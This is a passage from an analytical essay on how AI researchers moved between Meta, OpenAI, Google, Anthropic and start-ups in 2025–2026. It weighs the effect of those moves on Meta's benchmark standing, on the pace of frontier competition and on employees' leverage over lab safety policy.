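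Meta, then called Facebook, had stayed out of the earlier agreements. In August 2008 Google executive Jonathan Rosenberg asked Facebook's chief operating officer, Sheryl Sandberg, to "substantially lower the rate" at which it hired from Google. Sandberg declined, according to a sworn statement reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Facebook refused to limit hiring of Google employees, Sandberg says* (2014). The refusal made Facebook a witness in the class action instead of a defendant (iTnews' *How Facebook avoided Google's fate in talent poaching class action*). Meta can therefore claim consistency, although open hiring was easy for it to support in both 2008 and 2025 because it was the company gaining staff.

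Trade secret law protects information that is valuable because it is secret and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret, such as the details of an unreleased model. A recruit who copied OpenAI's code for Meta could be in serious trouble, and so could Meta. But while the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 lets courts order people not to use or disclose secrets, it does not let them stop someone from taking a job just because of what that person knows. In the passages that the press quoted, Chen complained about losing people, and neither his memo nor Altman's message to staff accused the departing researchers of taking code, files or secrets. Those passages don't show what the companies' lawyers may have said to each other in private.

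Still, researchers take a lot of knowledge with them when they change jobs. Ng gave this as one reason for Meta's high pay, since a key employee may bring "insight into a competitor's technology" as well as future work. Someone who helped build o1 knows roughly which approaches worked and which wasted months, and OpenAI paid for those lessons. Some of that knowledge is ordinary professional skill, which people may take anywhere, and some might be a trade secret, but the two are often hard to tell apart. The loss of this knowledge is probably the best argument for Chen's comparison to a break-in. But OpenAI had gained in the same way. Jason Wei, who left it for Meta in July 2025, had worked at Google on chain-of-thought reasoning before OpenAI hired him and a close colleague, Hyung Won Chung, together in 2023.

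## What later events show about competition among frontier labs

Jiahui Yu, one of the eight researchers whose departures from OpenAI prompted Chen's memo, announced on 14 August 2026 that he was leaving Meta after fourteen months to start a company. Yu wrote that he had come to see something vital to humanity's future that few people were exploring, but did not say what it was, according to *小扎7亿重金挖来，华人AI大牛要离职创业，探索对人类未来至关重要的事* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology site Zhidongxi (智东西).

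The current employers of the other seven are harder to confirm, because journalists cover departures and rarely cover people who stay. The same report looked back at the seven Chinese researchers on Zuckerberg's June 2025 list, including Zhao, Bi and Ren, and named only Yu and Ruoming Pang as having left. (Pang was not on the list. He joined from Apple in July 2025.) So Zhao, Bi and Ren were probably still at Meta in August 2026. It is unclear from the report where Bansal and the three researchers from Zurich were.

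### Did high pay hold people?

Pang joined Meta on a package reportedly worth over $200 million and oversaw MSL's AI infrastructure, but left for OpenAI in February 2026, according to *OpenAI 5 Huge Hires From Google, Meta, OpenClaw And ServiceNow In 2026* (Haranas, 2026). If the package paid out evenly over four years, he would have earned about $29 million in his seven months at Meta and given up the other $171 million by leaving, unless OpenAI made up some of it. OpenAI had dropped its vesting cliff two months earlier, so any stock it gave him could start vesting quickly. Pengchuan Zhang, another Meta research scientist, announced a move to OpenAI the same month to work on robotics and world models, which predict how an environment will change.

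Andrew Tulloch worked at Meta for eleven years, left for OpenAI in 2023, and later co-founded Thinking Machines Lab with Mira Murati, OpenAI's former technology chief. In 2025 Meta offered him a package worth up to $1.5 billion, depending on bonuses and stock performance. He refused, but rejoined Meta some months later on undisclosed terms, according to *Meta 明星 AI 研究员安德鲁 · 塔洛克宣布离职* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of Wall Street Journal reporting.

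On 9 September 2026, Tulloch told colleagues he was leaving Meta. The company had launched its AI agent, Muse, the day before, and Albergotti (2026), in *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta*, reported that Tulloch had delayed leaving until the launch. He moved to Anthropic, where, according to InternetUA's *Зірковий дослідник ШІ залишає Meta та переходить до Anthropic* (2026), he works on making training and inference (running a finished model) more efficient.

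Meta was also still gaining people. Luke Metz left OpenAI in 2024 to co-found Thinking Machines, rejoined OpenAI in early 2026, and moved to Meta that August to work under Wang. An unnamed source confirmed the move to Meta, according to *Meta hires OpenAI veteran Luke Metz* (Fried, 2026). Barret Zoph, another co-founder of Thinking Machines, also left OpenAI in August, for Google.

Google was losing people more senior than these. Southern (2026) reported in *Google Loses Two Top AI Researchers To OpenAI & Anthropic* that Noam Shazeer, who co-led Google's Gemini models, and John Jumper, known for the protein-structure system AlphaFold, left for OpenAI and Anthropic within a week of each other in June. In August Jeff Dean, who had been at Google since 1999, left to launch a start-up with several other researchers. Demis Hassabis stopped running Google DeepMind day to day the same month to become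 Alphabet's chief scientist, according to The Week's *Google* (2026), a digest of press commentary.

| Researcher | Moves |
|---|---|
| Ruoming Pang | Apple to Meta (July 2025), to OpenAI (February 2026) |
| Pengchuan Zhang | Meta to OpenAI (February 2026) |
| Noam Shazeer | Google to OpenAI (June 2026) |
| John Jumper | Google to Anthropic (June 2026) |
| Jiahui Yu | Google to OpenAI (2023), to Meta (June 2025), to a new company (August 2026) |
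| Jeff Dean | Google to a new company (August 2026) |
| Luke Metz | OpenAI to Thinking Machines (2024), back to OpenAI (early 2026), to Meta (August 2026) |
| Barret Zoph | Thinking Machines to OpenAI, to Google (August 2026) |
| Andrew Tulloch | Meta to OpenAI (2023), to Thinking Machines, back to Meta, to Anthropic (September 2026) |

A table like this exaggerates how much researchers move because it includes only those who moved. Calculating a retention rate would require knowing how many researchers each lab hired and how many were still there a year later, and Meta has published neither number. The cases still show that a nine-figure package doesn't reliably keep a researcher for four years.

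Meta may not have needed four years, though. Yu stayed long enough to lead the multimodal work on Meta's new models, and Tulloch stayed until the launch. For a company starting over, a year from someone who knows how to build a frontier model could be worth a very high price.

Later moves also cast doubt on Altman's prediction that missionaries would beat mercenaries. Metz left OpenAI twice in about two years, the second time for Meta, which Altman had accused of hiring mercenaries. OpenAI hired Pang, who had looked like a mercenary by Altman's standard when he joined Meta, though he presumably gave up a lot of money to leave it. Most of these people have not publicly explained their moves.

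### Did the hires make Meta a leading lab?

MSL released its first model, Muse Spark, in April 2026, nine months after Zuckerberg announced the lab. It scored 52, compared with 18 for Llama 4 Maverick, on the Intelligence Index, a combined measure of models' abilities from the independent testing company Artificial Analysis. According to 智东西, that put it between Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6. Some of the increase probably came from Muse Spark being a reasoning model, unlike Maverick, because reasoning raises scores on hard problems regardless of which lab builds the model.

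Meta released three more versions over the next five months. On 2 September, the strongest setting of Muse Spark 1.3, then in limited preview for Meta's partners, scored 62 and ranked third overall, behind Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5, according to a post by the testers carried in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 Scores 62 on Intelligence Index, Sits Third Overall* (2026). A day later, Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gave OpenAI's new flagship 61. The two models also performed about equally as coding agents, which write and run code with little supervision. Zuckerberg had given himself about a year to reach the frontier, and fourteen months later he could fairly claim to have done so.

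The claim looked much weaker by November. *A 44-minute call and a memo* (Witman, 2026) notes that in October Meta released Muse Wonder, the lab's first model that the company itself calls frontier-class. Two weeks later, Artificial Analysis (2026) rebuilt its index with harder tests, so the new scores can't be compared directly with the old ones. *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) gave Muse Wonder a score of 44.

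| Date (2026) | Index | Competitors | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2–3 September | Old | Claude Fable 5.1: 66; GPT-6 Astra: 61 | Muse Spark 1.3: 62 |
| 27 October to 9 November | New | Claude Opus 5.5: 58; GPT-6 Astra: 57; Gemini 4 Argon: 50 | Muse Wonder: 44 |
| 17 November | New | Claude Fable 5.2: first; GPT-6.2 Astra: 62; Gemini 4 Carbon: 60 | No newer flagship score |

GPT-6 Astra appears on both versions of the index, so a rough comparison is possible. Meta's best model was one point ahead of it in September, and Meta's newer model was thirteen points behind it in November. Faster progress at OpenAI can't explain the change, because GPT-6 Astra is the same model in both rows.

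The new tests are the most likely explanation. Private test sets or held-out answers now make up 60% of the index, so companies have less chance to tune a model to the questions. New tests of coding and scientific research count for 30%. Nobody has shown that Meta tuned its models to the old tests, but after the LMArena affair with Llama 4, the newer score is safer to rely on.

It is also unclear which Meta model to compare. The September score of 44 came from a restricted preview. A VentureBeat headline that Witman links to mentions a stronger version, Muse Wonder Full, which Meta doesn't offer through its API (the service that lets developers use a model in their own software). If that version is much better, 44 understates what Meta can do, but it would have to score 16 points higher to match Google's best model. Even Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese start-up Moonshot, scored 46.

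Meta does better on price. Its small model Muse Ember scores 36, the same as Claude Haiku 5.5, but costs $0.14 per task compared with Haiku's $0.41. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that by 17 November only OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had models on the Pareto frontier for cost, where no other model is both cheaper and at least as good. A cheap, competent assistant may suit Meta's business better than the top score would. Witman reports that the Muse app passed 2.5 million downloads in about two weeks. This evidence doesn't show that Meta is the leading lab, but it does show that Meta recovered from Llama 4 and became a serious competitor.

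It is unclear how much of Meta's recovery came from the hires, because the company also spent heavily. On a podcast with Wang in October 2026, Zuckerberg recalled an April 2025 memo in which Wang told him that "talent density", meaning a small team of very good people, mattered most. Zuckerberg also described deciding to spend "like $100 billion or $200 billion". Meta's capital spending was $72.2 billion in 2025, and it expects to spend $130 billion to $145 billion in 2026. MediaPost's *Meta Hires Thinking Machines Lab Co-Founder For 'Superintelligence' Efforts* (2026) put Meta's three-year plan for the United States at over $600 billion. Susan Li, the chief financial officer, warned Wang that a bad model would be "very, very bad in financial terms".

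Meta's new team, new infrastructure and extra chips all arrived within about a year, and they depended on one another. Researchers came partly for the computing power, and Meta would have had little reason to buy so much of it without people who could use it. We therefore can't separate the new team's effect from that of the larger budget. Behemoth offers some evidence that the people mattered, because Meta already had a great many chips in spring 2025 and still held that model back. But it doesn't show that these particular hires mattered or that they were worth what Meta paid.

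The big labs evidently have enough depth to lose well-known researchers and carry on. Seventeen months after Chen's memo, OpenAI had the second-best model in the world by this index. Google had the third-best, five months after Shazeer and Jumper left. Zuckerberg's theory of small teams implies that a few dozen researchers decide which lab leads, so losing Zhao and the others should have hurt OpenAI badly. Both companies hired replacements, however, and Google may not have felt the full effect yet because a model takes many months to build.

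### Does the movement speed up the race?

The 2025 dispute was about pay and staff, so any link between this kind of hiring and safety is an inference.

The worrying interpretation is that people like Metz take know-how with them when they move, which helps the labs behind catch up. As its lead shrinks, the lab in front has less time to test a model before a rival releases a comparable one. Departures also add competitors, as Dean's did, and Alphabet even invested in his start-up.

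Meta's record fits this account, since the company had a good reasoning model within a year of hiring people who had built OpenAI's. But other labs had built reasoning models before MSL existed, so the basic method was no longer OpenAI's secret. Meta would surely have built one eventually without the hires. They probably saved it some months, though it is hard to say how many.

It is also unclear whether keeping know-how inside one company would be safer. A lab with a long lead could use the time for testing, or to pull further ahead with nobody able to check its work. Researchers who change labs also take safety methods with them. If hiring between labs makes them more evenly matched, the effect on safety depends largely on whether they can agree to slow down together, which is harder when there are more labs.

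### Researchers' power over their employers

The scarcity of researchers that made Meta's offers so large also gives them influence over the companies they work for. Curi (2026) argues in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* that the 2025 bidding gave the best of them "enormous leverage over their employers". They can criticise company policy in public because they are so hard to replace. An OpenAI investor told Curi that chief executives must put safety first and accept regulation if they want to keep such people.

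Most of the examples come from OpenAI. Its president, Greg Brockman, dropped a plan to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had openly criticised. The company also supported a transparency bill in Illinois and, at a late stage, a bill on independent audits in California. Employees told Curi they had helped bring about the change. An OpenAI spokesperson instead attributed the company's positions to what it was seeing in its technology and how fast that technology was advancing.

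Both explanations could be true. A third is that political hostility to AI had grown and safety incidents had drawn more scrutiny, so executives who saw some regulation as inevitable had their own reasons to help write it. People in Washington evidently disagree about how much the researchers changed OpenAI. One source close to the Trump administration complained that they had "neutered" the company, while a White House official called it an incredible partner.

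This power also predates Meta's hiring. In November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, most of the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, and the board took him back within days. The 2025 bidding strengthened a threat that employees had already used. Curi's cases come from OpenAI and Anthropic, with Google employees among those who signed public letters. None comes from Meta, which did the most to push up pay.

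On 1 October 2026 OpenAI fired three employees for allegedly mishandling sensitive information. Curi took the firings as a sign of how much dissent the company would tolerate. OpenAI's stated reason was a breach of trust, and outsiders can't check which description is closer to the truth. Large stock grants may also make employees more cautious about dissent. A researcher with millions of dollars in unvested shares loses them by resigning, and has a reason not to want a slowdown because the shares are worth more if the company grows quickly.

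Some employees have pressed for one anyway. In July 2026 more than 1,000 people at AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Most of them can't have been among the few researchers who get nine-figure offers, so the letter's influence came more from the number of signers than from the market value of any one of them.

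It also matters that they wrote to the government, because threatening to leave does little to slow the industry as a whole. The threat works well against a single employer because a competitor gains the researcher that the employer loses. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned over safety in September 2026 and publicly attacked the company's safety practices, and several colleagues endorsed the criticism while keeping their jobs. For most of the researchers who moved between labs that year, including Jumper and Tulloch, who both chose Anthropic, there is no public evidence that safety was the reason.
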